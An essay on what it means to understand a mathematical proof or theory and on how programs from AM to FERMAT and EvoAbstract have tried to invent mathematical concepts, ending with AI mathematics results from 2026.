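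Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. If every region had six or more, and three borders met at each corner, V − E + F would be 0 or less, but Euler's formula says it is 2. So only the case of five neighbours remains. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he could handle this case with more colour swaps, and mathematicians accepted his proof for 11 years before someone found the mistake. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken settled the case in the 1970s with a list of more than a thousand arrangements of regions. Any smallest map that needs five colours must contain at least one of these arrangements, and they used a computer to check that it can't contain any.

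In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem changed what a proof is. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument as starting from three traditional features of proofs: they convince people, a person can survey them, and they can be formalised. Nobody could survey the four colour proof, since checking the computer's calculations by hand would take more than a lifetime. Mathematicians accepted it because they trusted the computer, and that trust was based on evidence about how machines behave, as in an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that the four colour theorem was the first theorem people knew from experience instead of from reasoning alone, and that mathematics could no longer claim a certainty that natural science lacks.

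Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that a good mathematician's proof doesn't become a new kind of proof if it is too complicated for me to follow, or even for anyone to follow. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical side but saw nothing new in this, since the same is true of calculations by people. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the four-color proof isn't entirely deductive, but said that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. Secco and Pereira report that Appel remembered an early audience in which people over forty couldn't believe a proof by computer and people under forty couldn't believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

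Together, these replies make a good case that the theorem is about as certain as others with long proofs. They don't explain why the proof still disappointed people who had no doubts about it. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubt and came from a desire to understand.

O. Bradley Bassler calls a proof locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can see why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four colour proof is not locally surveyable, but it is globally surveyable to a fair degree. Anyone who has followed the cases of three and four neighbours knows what the computer was looking for and why its success proves the theorem. But nobody knows why all those arrangements turned out as they did. E. R. Swart argued that if this proof explains nothing, then neither does any other proof by cases, even one short enough to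 do in one's head.

### Plans and abilities

Philosophers have since tried to say what it means to understand a proof, and according to Boston Review, no two of them agree. Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Lea Morris say it means rationally reconstructing the proof's underlying plan, while Jeremy Avigad says it means having the abilities that let a person reason successfully.

The proof of the extreme value theorem shows how a plan differs from a list of steps. One step introduces the sets "all numbers below t", one for each value t that the function takes. A reader can check every line about these sets without knowing why the proof uses them. Someone who knows the plan can work out the reason. Compactness turns any cover into a finite one, so the proof needs a cover for which no finite part would be enough if the function had no greatest value, and these sets are the obvious choice.

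Plans can also survive mistakes in the details. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) follows several proofs whose flaws mathematicians found and then corrected, as happened with Wiles's proof. But a persuasive plan can still be wrong. Kempe's plan was clear enough to convince people for 11 years, but it failed in one of its four cases.

Abilities are easier for someone else to test. We could ask whether a continuous function must have a greatest value on the numbers above 0 and up to 1. A person who understands the proof should answer no, offer 1/x as an example, and explain that the proof fails because this set is not compact. A person who has only memorised the proof may be unable to do any of this. Abilities also come in different kinds, which fits what Thurston found with the derivative. Defining understanding by abilities also works for a theory such as topology, which has no single plan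 to reconstruct. But somebody has to decide which abilities count, and a list that suits specialists may be useless for judging students.

### Shareable proofs and checked proofs

De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, makes being understandable to people part of the definition of a proof. She revises Tymoczko's list of the features of a proof, replacing "convincing" with "shareable". An argument is shareable if people with the right training could grasp its content from some presentation of it. A proof is then a shareable, correct deductive argument from accepted premises. She imagines extraterrestrials for whom the step from the axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem is easy. They could know, by reason alone, many results that they had no way to share with us.

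Shareability comes in degrees, and making an argument more shareable in one way can make it less so in another. More people can follow a long proof that uses only basic techniques, but experts can check a short proof that uses advanced machinery faster and more reliably. A proof can also be shareable without having been shared. Bessis says he never wrote down his best theorem, apart from an informal remark on the last slide of a talk.

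De Toffoli and the philosopher Eamon Duede apply this idea to AI in their December 2026 article, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Many mathematicians regard formal proof as the ideal and ordinary proofs as incomplete versions of it. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider that view. Historically, a proof contained ideas that people could grasp, discuss and reuse, and in principle anyone could check it without having to trust somebody else. A formal proof that nobody can follow offers none of those ideas.

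The opposite view is that a checked proof settles the truth whether or not anyone follows it. This view rests on a definition that goes back about a century to David Hilbert and doesn't depend on readers. As Nesterov (2026) explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, a proof is a list of formal statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A then B". Nesterov thinks mathematicians told themselves "a convenient lie" when they claimed to work this way, since he knows of nobody who tried to submit an article in Hilbert's system. But he also notes that people readily accept software on formal grounds. For example, a neural network that wins at chess counts as a chess program even though nobody can say what insight lets it win.

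Duede has defended part of this view himself. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, he and Kevin Davey argue that Appel and Haken's program gave them mathematical knowledge of the ordinary kind, because it automated human forms of reasoning. They argue that language models are too opaque to provide such knowledge alone, but that a suitable proof checker can make up for the opacity. This is consistent with the later article if mathematicians want more from a proof than the knowledge that a theorem is true.

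The mathematician Najib Idrissi takes roughly this position in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He writes that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value even if the proof doesn't illuminate anything. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested, but he wouldn't consider the work done until he understood what made the answer true. This is more convincing than the view that such a proof has no value. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to play its proper roles in mathematical practice. Wiles's 1993 argument illustrates why it isn't necessary, since it was full of usable ideas even though it had a gap.

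We learn much less from checking the proofs in a theory than from checking the proof of a single theorem, because the check doesn't cover the choice of definitions. A machine could produce a theory that is entirely correct but gives nobody a reason to adopt it.

### Six tests and how group theory does on them

These accounts suggest six tests for a theory, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. People understand what its definitions and main theorems say.
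2. A person can check each step of its proofs.
3. Someone can explain the plan of its main arguments in an hour.
4. An expert can say what each hypothesis is for.
5. A student can use the definitions on a new problem.
6. Other people can extend the theory without help from the machine that made it.

Elementary group theory passes them all. Its definition takes a few sentences, and its first important result is Lagrange's theorem, that the size of any group H inside a finite group G divides the size of G. The proof combines each member g of G with every member of H to form a block called gH. Each block is as large as H, because if gh = gk for members h and k of H, combining both sides with the inverse of g gives h = k. Any two blocks gH and fH that share a member are identical. If gh = fk for some h and k in H, then g is f combined with kh⁻¹, which belongs to H, so everything in gH is also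 in fH, and the same argument works in reverse. Every g lies in its own block gH, so the blocks split G into parts the size of H, and the size of H must divide the size of G.

A person can check this proof in a few minutes, and its plan is to cut the large group into copies of the small one. An expert can also explain why the proof needs inverses. The numbers −1, 0 and 1 under multiplication are not a group, because 0 has no inverse. Multiplying the smaller system {0, 1} by each of the three numbers gives the blocks {0, −1}, {0} and {0, 1}. The block {0} is smaller than the others, and all three blocks share 0 without being identical. Both halves of the proof therefore fail, since one requires blocks of equal size and the other requires that different blocks never overlap.

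For a new problem, a student could try to find every group with seven members. The student can take any member except the neutral one and keep combining it with itself. The results form a group within the original one, with more than one member. Its size must divide 7, so it is the whole group. Every group with seven members is therefore a single cycle.

How a theory does on the tests depends on its presentation as well as its theorems. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh admits in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* that he doesn't really know the axioms for a group. When a course requires them, he thinks of examples and counterexamples and writes down properties until the two are clearly apart, with slightly different results each time. He contrasts this with a definition of a group that needs only one axiom:

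x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Every group obeys this equation, because z cancels, then y, then x, leaving only u. It is harder to prove that anything that obeys the equation is a group. William McCune did so with a theorem-proving program called OTTER, which produced a proof of about thirty lines. Venkatesh quotes the first three lines and challenges readers to work out how each leads to the next. He says he could never use this definition in his course. By Tegmark's standard, the one-axiom version and the usual one are the same theory, since each version's axioms follow from the other's. But a student who had only the one-axiom version would struggle even to recognise that the symmetries of a square form a group.

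If people can't follow a machine's theory, the reason may be the machine's choice of axioms, which a person might be able to replace. People may also begin to understand a theory before it has exact axioms. Venkatesh and his co-authors worked out a large part of their theory of "hyperspherical varieties" before they had the five axioms that now define these varieties. They relied on examples, ways to make new ones, and a list of properties that every example should have.

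A theory can also fail an easier test and pass a harder one. People can't check every step of the four colour proof, but they can explain its plan in an hour. They can also explain why the map has to be flat. On the surface of a ring, V − E + F is 0, so every region can have six neighbours, and a closed chain of regions need not separate one side from the other. A student can use Kempe's swap to prove that five colours are always enough, because with a fifth colour the swap works for a region with five neighbours. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far clearly passed only the first test. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), no human has read it through.

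### Does understanding have to sit in one head?

A finite group is simple if it can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number can't be factored. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all. nLab's *classification of finite simple groups* gives 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. One family consists of the groups of prime size, such as the group with seven members.

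The original proof is more than 10,000 pages long and spread over about 500 articles by more than 100 people, according to Plus Magazine. Many mathematicians were sceptical of it, with some reason, because it had several problems. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith took seven years and two books to resolve the largest one. In 2004 Aschbacher wrote that, to his knowledge, this had closed the last gap.

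De Toffoli counts the classification as a proof, because many people can grasp an argument together when each works on a part. She draws on Kenny Easwaran's idea that a proof is transferable if there is no step that every expert has to take on trust. Each expert still takes most of the steps on trust. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023) also use the classification to examine how a group of people can know something.

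A community can check a proof together without understanding it. Ten thousand people could each check 1,700 lines of a 17-million-line proof without needing to know what their lines were for. Work on the classification of finite simple groups was different, because people could understand what a part proved without having read it. One part is a 255-page paper that Walter Feit and John Thompson published in 1963. *Finite Simple Groups* points out that its result is very easy to state: every finite group of odd size is solvable, meaning it can be built up in stages from groups of prime size. A specialist elsewhere in the project could conclude that any simple group not of prime size must have an even number of members, and work on that case.

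Daniel Gorenstein also proposed a plan for the whole proof and helped carry it out. So a community can divide up the details, but somebody has to understand the plan, and people working on neighbouring parts need shared definitions and theorems. A machine's theory could be far too long for one person and still be understandable if it could be divided into parts connected in this way. If people couldn't understand the individual parts, adding more readers wouldn't help much.

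Understanding of this kind is also easy to lose. As a student, Thurston found that much of what specialists knew was in their heads and that documents were secondary. He later watched most of that knowledge disappear from the field of foliations. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that a written theorem transmits a capacity to think that each reader has to rebuild. Specialists have been rewriting the classification of finite simple groups as a self-contained proof of about 5,000 pages, and by 2018 they had published seven of an expected eleven volumes, according to nLab.

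### Making sense and figuring out

A community can understand a theory without having fitted it into the rest of mathematics. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, which the mathematicians Asaf Hadari and Thomas Koberda finished five days after the Riemann proof appeared, allows for this by separating four things people do in mathematics. Knowledge is the body of available results and the arguments that support them. Understanding is a clear enough grasp of how a body of ideas fits together to ask good questions about it. Making sense means fitting whole theories into the rest of mathematics, which changes both. Figuring out means finding the words and concepts that first make a confusing situation intelligible.

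When the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified the Riemann proof, the mathematical community gained knowledge, because it could now give public grounds for accepting the theorem. For Hadari and Koberda, it is a further task to explain why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead.

People usually take longer to make sense of a theory than to understand it. They can understand a formal system with arbitrary rules that connects to nothing else, just as they can understand a board game. Tappenden's joint theory of milkshakes and Saturn would pass most of the six tests, since it is easy to follow and nobody would need a machine to extend it. By contrast, when Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai discovered a geometry in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines fails, mathematicians eventually had to revise their idea of what a geometry is. A machine's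 theory could require a revision as large, and people might understand the theory well for years before they knew what to do with it.

Hadari and Koberda's first example of figuring out is Langlands's letter to Weil, seventeen handwritten pages that led to thousands of pages of mathematics by other people. Another is Property (T), a condition on groups that David Kazhdan formulated. It looks obscure at first, but it turned out to separate many "large" groups from "small" ones. The foresight involved impresses Hadari and Koberda, because most propositions someone could formulate would interest hardly anyone. The six tests can't detect this foresight, since they apply only once somebody has a theory to present.

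## How have programs been made to invent concepts and theories?

Programs have invented mathematical concepts since the 1970s. Most combine old definitions into new ones, then score the results to decide which to develop further. Combining definitions is easy to automate, but almost every such program has had difficulty scoring them, because nobody has found a reliable way for a machine to judge whether a definition is good.

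### Why definitions are harder to train on than proofs

A program can learn to prove theorems by reinforcement learning. It attempts a proof, a proof assistant such as Lean accepts or rejects it, and training makes the choices that led to accepted proofs more likely. This works even for statements that no person has proved, but not for definitions, because Lean accepts pointless definitions as well as good ones.

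Barkeshli and colleagues say that nobody knows what quantity a program should maximise when it explores mathematics freely. Some rewards come from outside, such as a point for winning a game or proving a given theorem. The program calculates others itself, and the simplest is a point for reaching any new situation. That reward works well in a maze, which has a limited number of corridors, but in mathematics it would reward an endless supply of new but worthless statements.

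Barkeshli and colleagues suggest rewarding a program for solving problems from a large class. For example, the program could receive random equations to solve in whole numbers and score a point whenever it solves one or shows that it has no solution. Good definitions should raise its score over time. But if the program wrote forty definitions along the way, researchers couldn't tell from the score alone which of them had helped. Barkeshli and colleagues regard how to reward abstraction as an open research problem.

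### AM and its lists

The best-known early program is AM, from 1976. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how it started with a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. The heuristics put small tasks on an agenda, each with a priority and the reasons for it. One task was to generalise primes, because they had proved so useful. In an hour, AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at theorems such as unique factorisation, the fact that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

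Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traced how AM arrived at numbers. AM started with lists and a test, supplied by Lenat, for whether two lists are equal. It loosened this into a test for whether two lists have the same length. A heuristic named CANONIZE then searched for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal, and found one by replacing every item with the token T. For example, (cat, dog, hat) and (red, blue, green) both become (T, T, T). Joining lists in this form is equivalent to addition, since joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives a list of five Ts.

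AM arrived at primes using a simpler heuristic. When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, it defined a new concept for the overlap. It found that a number's factors sometimes form a pair, as 1 and 7 do for 7, and defined a concept for numbers with this property. Another heuristic restricts an operation to an interesting special case. AM restricted addition to primes, found that the sums covered the even numbers, and so reached Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

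Critics suspected that these discoveries depended a lot on how Lenat had coded the program. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat agreed with them about reporting standards and explained that much of AM's power came from writing and testing tiny programs in Lisp. That language has mathematical roots, so a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another sensible piece of mathematics. For example, a test for equal lists can check whether the first items match and then do the same with the rest of each list. Deleting the comparison of items leaves a test for equal length.

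Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, also considered the choice of representation crucial. They thought AM stopped making progress because it couldn't discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as one more field to explore, which turned out to be much harder than he had expected.

Haase found, more specifically, that CANONIZE worked only once. It could recognise only groupings that come from simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting items, and a row of identical Ts gave it nothing more to group. Lenat also supplied the connection with counting when he named the new concept "Numbers". Haase concluded that a discovery program must be able to build new concepts from the ones it has already made. His program Cyrano turned each number into a class, such as the class of all five-item lists, so that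 it could later group the classes themselves, for instance by remainder, but it had not yet done so when he wrote.

AM reached primes from a starting point of lists, but Lisp and Lenat's heuristics had already built arithmetic into the space it searched. It also produced plenty of worthless concepts there, such as an operation that tests whether two things are equal and then puts the answer, true or false, into a set.

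### HR and its production rules

HR, which Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described in 2000, needed fewer components. It used a small set of production rules, which are general recipes for turning existing definitions into new ones. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer system with rules of the same kind. Four of its rules are enough for an example, in which a program starts with only the relation "d divides n".

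1. *Size* counts the things that meet a condition. Counting the possible values of d gives the number of divisors of n, which mathematicians write as τ(n). The divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, so τ(12) = 6.
2. *Specialize* fixes a value. Setting τ(n) to 2 gives 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, which are the primes.
3. *Compose* puts one definition inside another. Putting τ(n) in place of d in "d divides m" gives "τ(n) divides m".
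4. *Match* makes two variables equal. Setting m equal to n gives "τ(n) divides n".

Mathematicians call a number refactorable if it is divisible by the number of divisors it has. The first refactorable numbers are 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18 and 24. For example, 8 is refactorable because it has four divisors and is divisible by 4. The number 10 also has four divisors but isn't divisible by 4, so it isn't refactorable.

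Other rules produce conjectures. One produces conjectures that a definition has no examples beyond a short list. For numbers that are both prime and refactorable, the list would contain only 2. This is correct, because a prime has two divisors and 2 is the only prime divisible by 2. Another rule produces conjectures that one property implies another. The odd refactorable numbers below 1,000 are 1, 9, 225, 441 and 625, all of them squares, which suggests that every odd refactorable number is a square. This is also correct. If n is odd and refactorable, its number of divisors divides n and is therefore odd. Only squares have an odd number of divisors, because each divisor d can be paired with n/d, and the two are equal only when n is the square of d.

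A few mechanical steps have therefore led to a definition with a small theory of its own. The same rules also lead to the numbers with exactly seven divisors, the numbers whose number of divisors has exactly three divisors, and so on without end. HR's designers wrote measures of interest by hand to deal with this, and Tsoukalas and colleagues reimplemented five of them:

- Parsimony favours concepts with few inputs.
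- Applicability is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept.
- Comprehensibility favours concepts that took few steps to construct.
- Novelty compares a concept's examples with those of other concepts.
- Productivity counts how often later steps use the concept.

We can try some of these measures on the numbers from 1 to 12. Primes and refactorable numbers tie on parsimony, since both definitions describe a single number, and on applicability, since each has five examples in that range. Primes score better on comprehensibility because they took two steps to build from "d divides n", while refactorable numbers took three. Mathematicians would also favor primes, but probably not for this reason, since the numbers with exactly seven divisors also took two steps.

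### Naming repeated fragments

Library-learning programs get their concepts from problems they have already solved. Two examples are DreamCoder and Stitch, whose tasks usually consist of inputs and outputs for which the system has to write a program. Given the input "1 2 3" and the output "2 4 6", for instance, it should write a program that doubles each number. As Barkeshli and colleagues describe it, the process goes roughly as follows:

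1. The system solves as many tasks as it can. DreamCoder searches through possible programs with the help of a neural network that suggests which functions to try. It also makes up practice tasks by combining functions it has already learned.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in the solutions.
3. It gives a name to the fragments that shorten the whole collection.
4. It returns to the tasks with these names available as basic functions.

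To choose which fragments to name, Stitch takes the total length of the solutions and subtracts the length of the new definition and the length of the rewritten solutions. Suppose five solutions have 10 symbols each and share a fragment of 6 symbols. Their total length is 50. The definition has 6 symbols, and each solution shrinks to 5 (the 4 others and the new name), so the saving is 50 − 6 − 25 = 19. With two solutions, the saving would be 20 − 6 − 10 = 4. With only one, it would be 10 − 6 − 5 = −1, so Stitch wouldn't name the fragment.

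In later rounds, a fragment can contain names from earlier rounds, so a short definition can stand for a long program. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that the time it takes to find a fragment grows exponentially with its length. If so, a system could build a large concept in several small layers even if it could never find it in a single search.

Library learning therefore has a training signal for definitions, but that signal is compression, which only partly matches what mathematicians value. The functions a system learns also depend heavily on its tasks, which somebody has to choose. A system that practises on lists will learn functions for lists.

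### Conjecturing from axioms

Minimo, a more recent system, sets its own tasks. It starts with axioms, such as those of arithmetic, and uses no human proofs. A language model trained only on Minimo's own output writes conjectures, and a prover tries to prove them by sampling many sequences of steps and concentrating on the promising ones. The probabilities from this search indicate how hard each theorem was to prove. The language model trains on these difficulty estimates to write conjectures that the prover can only just prove, so the conjectures get harder as the prover improves.

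Minimo also learns from failed proof searches. If it tries to prove a + b = b + a but proves only 0 + a = a, it can treat the attempt as a successful proof of 0 + a = a. This gives it many more successes to learn from, especially early on, when it can prove very little.

This loop provides exercises at the right level, but a statement can be hard to prove and still be uninteresting. Proving from the axioms that 137 × 29 = 3,973 takes many steps, and almost nobody would care about the result. Minimo also explores only the consequences of the concepts in its starting axioms. It writes no definitions, so it could at best develop a theory whose definitions somebody else had chosen.

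### Evolving a measure of interest

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to have a program learn the scoring rule. They first built FERMAT, a game-like environment. A position is a graph of the definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far, with links showing how each one arose. A move applies one of nine rules for making definitions, applies one of four rules for making conjectures, or sends a conjecture to an automatic prover. Each concept has a formal definition, a program that tests whether something is an example, and stored examples and non-examples.

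The player earns a point for each item it produces that is on a list of known mathematics. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, up to Goldbach's conjecture. A second list has 67 items about the number system with 27 members. The player chooses its moves using an interestingness measure, a short Python program that scores each concept in the context of the theory so far.

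EvoAbstract, the system that writes these measures, evolves them in four separate populations over 64 rounds. In each round, it shows the language model GPT-4o-mini some of the best measures so far and has it write new ones. Each new measure guides 16 one-minute games, and the measures that earn the most points serve as examples in the next round. Every eighth round, GPT-4o-mini also reads the best measures and adds reusable pieces of them to a library that later measures can call. This is library learning again, except that a language model chooses which pieces to name.

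Tsoukalas and colleagues mainly compared EvoAbstract with FunSearch, an earlier evolutionary method from Google DeepMind that has no such library. They also tested random moves, the HR measures, and 64 measures that the larger model GPT-4o wrote without evolution. The figures below are the average number of list items found per game, from three starting points. For FunSearch and EvoAbstract, they come from the best measure in each of four runs.

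| How the player chose | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | 27-member number system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Five HR measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Comprehensibility alone | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, average measure | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best measure | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

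Evolution helped a great deal when the player started with basic arithmetic, and much less when it started with almost nothing. The evidence that the library improved performance is weak. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch from only one starting point, by about 1.6 items, and its four runs there had a standard deviation of 10.5. From the other two starting points, it improved faster at first and then stalled. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to "lock-in": once the library held some successful functions, the language model had difficulty writing anything different. The library did make the measures easier to read, and some of its functions were new versions of HR's hand-written measures. One compared the number of examples with the number of non-examples. Another function, with no counterpart in HR, scored a concept by the variety of rules used to make it.

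The player rediscovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and τ, the number of divisors, from zero, successor and equality. It reached powers and primes from basic arithmetic. In the 27-member system, it defined the operation of adding something to itself three times but never conjectured that the result is always 0. It had more trouble with the conjectures on the list than with the definitions, probably because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture.

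Some of the failures came from the scoring. Even the best measures rated equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. When the player did find primes, it rarely made good use of them because the graph was already so large. AM had found a use for primes almost at once, with heuristics that Lenat had written for doing mathematics. FERMAT's player had only a minute, and it used a measure that nobody had written by hand.

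A bigger limitation is that the points come from the textbook list, which stands in for the missing signal, so evolution finds measures that lead to what is already on the list. A definition better than the textbook's would get no points, and neither would anything in a subject that has no textbook.

### Learning from what mathematicians single out

Gangloff uses mathematicians' own choices to study which theorems are important. The study draws on three sets of theorems: the 3,205 that Mathlib's contributors mark as main results in their files, those on four curated lists of important theorems, and the 1,684 that Mathlib's documentation calls by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. These sets hardly overlap. For each set, the study fits a statistical model to determine how much weight to give to features such as the length of the proof and the number of layers beneath the theorem.

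The figures below are again shares of pairs ranked correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Marked as a main result | On a curated list | Has a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the theorem and proof | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model reading the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Both together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

A single set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the above-chance accuracy on all three sets. Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse, which is surprising if algebraists and probabilists value different things. The features may be too coarse to show such a difference. Individual authors, however, had small but stable differences in taste.

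The method also predicts curators' later choices. Gangloff trained it on the curated lists as they stood at earlier dates and had it rank the theorems that weren't yet on them. The theorems that curators added over the next two and a half years typically ranked above 87% to 89% of the others. Most were standard, widely taught results, so this forecasts additions to the lists better than it forecasts where research is heading. The signal is weaker in ordinary papers. Across 384,000 results from 20,144 papers, the language model picked the result that authors had stated in their introductions in 66.9% of pairs, compared with 52.9% using only features of the statement.

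So a program that generates theorems could already use a fairly good filter, but one that generates definitions could not. The language model picked the main definitions of a file in only 54.9% of pairs, and weights learned from theorems did so in 52.2%, which is close to chance. The language model was fairly small and dated from 2024, so a stronger one might do better. Gangloff advises keeping a new definition provisionally and judging it by its use, much as HR's productivity measure did.

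### Ten criteria for autonomous discovery

Barkeshli and colleagues drew up ten criteria for a program that discovers mathematics by itself:

1. It works in an open-ended language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts.
2. It produces proofs that others can verify.
3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, in the sense of not following easily from what it knows.
4. It proposes new theorems and proves them.
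5. It proposes new definitions.
6. It selects a few of its proposals as discoveries.
7. It gives reasons for the selection, which may be numerical.
8. It produces a research programme as well as proofs.
9. Independent tests, including human judgement, support its selection.
10. When it adds its discoveries to its knowledge and starts again, it keeps making new ones without limit.

The tenth is close to what Haase asked for in 1987, and AM would fail it. Several of the others are matters of degree. To apply the criteria, Barkeshli and colleagues had three AI models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.4 Pro) grade existing systems. Some of the grades are shown below, with the models in that order. Lilo is a relative of DreamCoder that combines a language model with Stitch, and AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to construct mathematical objects.

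| Criterion | Minimo | Lilo and Stitch | FERMAT | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable proofs | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | yes, yes, partly | partly, no, partly |
| Proposes and proves theorems | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | yes, yes, partly | partly, partly, partly |
| New definitions | no, no, no | yes, yes, partly | yes, yes, yes | no, yes, partly |
| Selects discoveries | yes, yes, no | partly, yes, partly | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
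| Research programme | partly, no, partly | partly, no, no | partly, partly, partly | partly, partly, partly |

Barkeshli and colleagues write that FERMAT scores highest on all the criteria, but in their table Minimo scores higher for producing verifiable proofs. They left out the graders' explanations, so it is hard to interpret results such as AlphaEvolve's grades for new definitions, where the three grading models each gave a different answer. The table is most useful where the graders agreed. They agreed that Minimo proves theorems but doesn't define anything new and that Lilo and Stitch do the reverse, and no grader gave any of these systems full marks for a research programme. The table covers only specialised systems, so it doesn't show how a general-purpose language model would do.

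Barkeshli and colleagues also propose judging a single concept by whether it helps solve an open problem or opens up new directions, and citations could show how much people use it. That seems a sounder test than any of the scores above, though it takes years to apply.

### Do fixed weights mean fixed concepts?

A language model can write new definitions as it reasons, so Asvin G.'s claim that language models reason with fixed concepts fails for explicit concepts. If agents put these definitions into a shared library, the new terms remain available beyond the original problem, and other agents can build on them. EvoAbstract did this on a small scale. GPT-4o-mini's weights never changed during a run, but later measures could call functions that hadn't existed at the start.

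The claim is more plausible for implicit concepts. A model's weights strongly influence which definitions it tries and which library entries it uses, and adding entries to the library doesn't change the weights. EvoAbstract's lock-in could be an example. Asvin G. also observes that people become fluent with a concept by practicing until they use it without thinking, as a student of graph theory does with the degree of a vertex. A model can gain some of this fluency from examples in its prompt, but it needs further training to retain it.

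He sees three ways machines might create explicit concepts. One is to extract a definition when similar proofs recur, as group theorists probably did with "normal subgroup". This is library learning applied to proofs. Another is to search a trained neural network for concepts it already uses and write them out as definitions. The most ambitious is to design new systems of axioms and judge them by how much mathematics they make possible, which again requires the missing score.

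Library learning alone would probably not have found the concept of degree that Euler needed for the bridges of Königsberg. Asvin G. thinks people often look for a new concept because they keep failing, whereas DreamCoder, Stitch and EvoAbstract take their fragments from successes. Nobody had found a successful walk around Königsberg, and solutions for other towns would have been lists of bridges in order, with no repeated fragment that counts the bridges on each piece of land.

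HR's rules could easily have produced the definition, though. Given the relation "bridge b touches land a", the rule *Size* counts the bridges for each piece of land, and that count is the degree. Asvin G. is right that the language of routes has no concept of degree, but a program can add it in one mechanical step. The same rule would also count the pieces of land that each bridge touches, which is always two and therefore doesn't help. A program would still need a reason to pursue the first count and drop the second.

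## Have the AI results of 2026 contained new theory or only new proofs?

The strongest AI results in mathematics in 2026 came from general-purpose language models working on particular problems, not from programs designed to invent concepts. These results could still contain new theory, because people often find a good definition while trying to solve a problem, as Cauchy and Weierstrass did with limits. The table below covers four of them.

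| Result | Who posed the problem | Existing ideas it used | New definition that others reused | Who made it readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196, on numbers that don't divide one another (April) | Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi, 1966 | A standard weighting of prime powers | Yes, but people wrote the definition | Eight mathematicians |
| Unit distance disproof, on points in the plane (May) | Erdős, 1946 | Towers of number systems (1964) and a counting argument (2007) | None | Nine mathematicians |
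| Jacobian counterexample, on reversing polynomial maps (July) | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | In hindsight, the factoring of cubic polynomials | None | Terence Tao and others |
| Faster 3SUM and shortest-path algorithms (October) | Computer scientists, over several decades | Matrix methods from 1981 and 1982 | None | Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams |

### Where the unit distance disproof came from

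The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance that occurs more often in the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1.

Two grid points are √65 apart if their coordinates differ by a and b with a² + b² = 65. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², there are 16 possible differences, counting signs and order. In a large grid of n points, nearly every point has 16 others at that distance, which makes almost 8n pairs.

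The 16 steps come from factoring. If we write the step (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, the primes 5 and 13 factor as (2 + i)(2 − i) and (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a step of length √65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and quarter-turns of each give four steps, for a total of 16. Including the prime 17 would double this to 32. But each new prime makes the steps longer, so the grid has to grow too, and the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, in the sense that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

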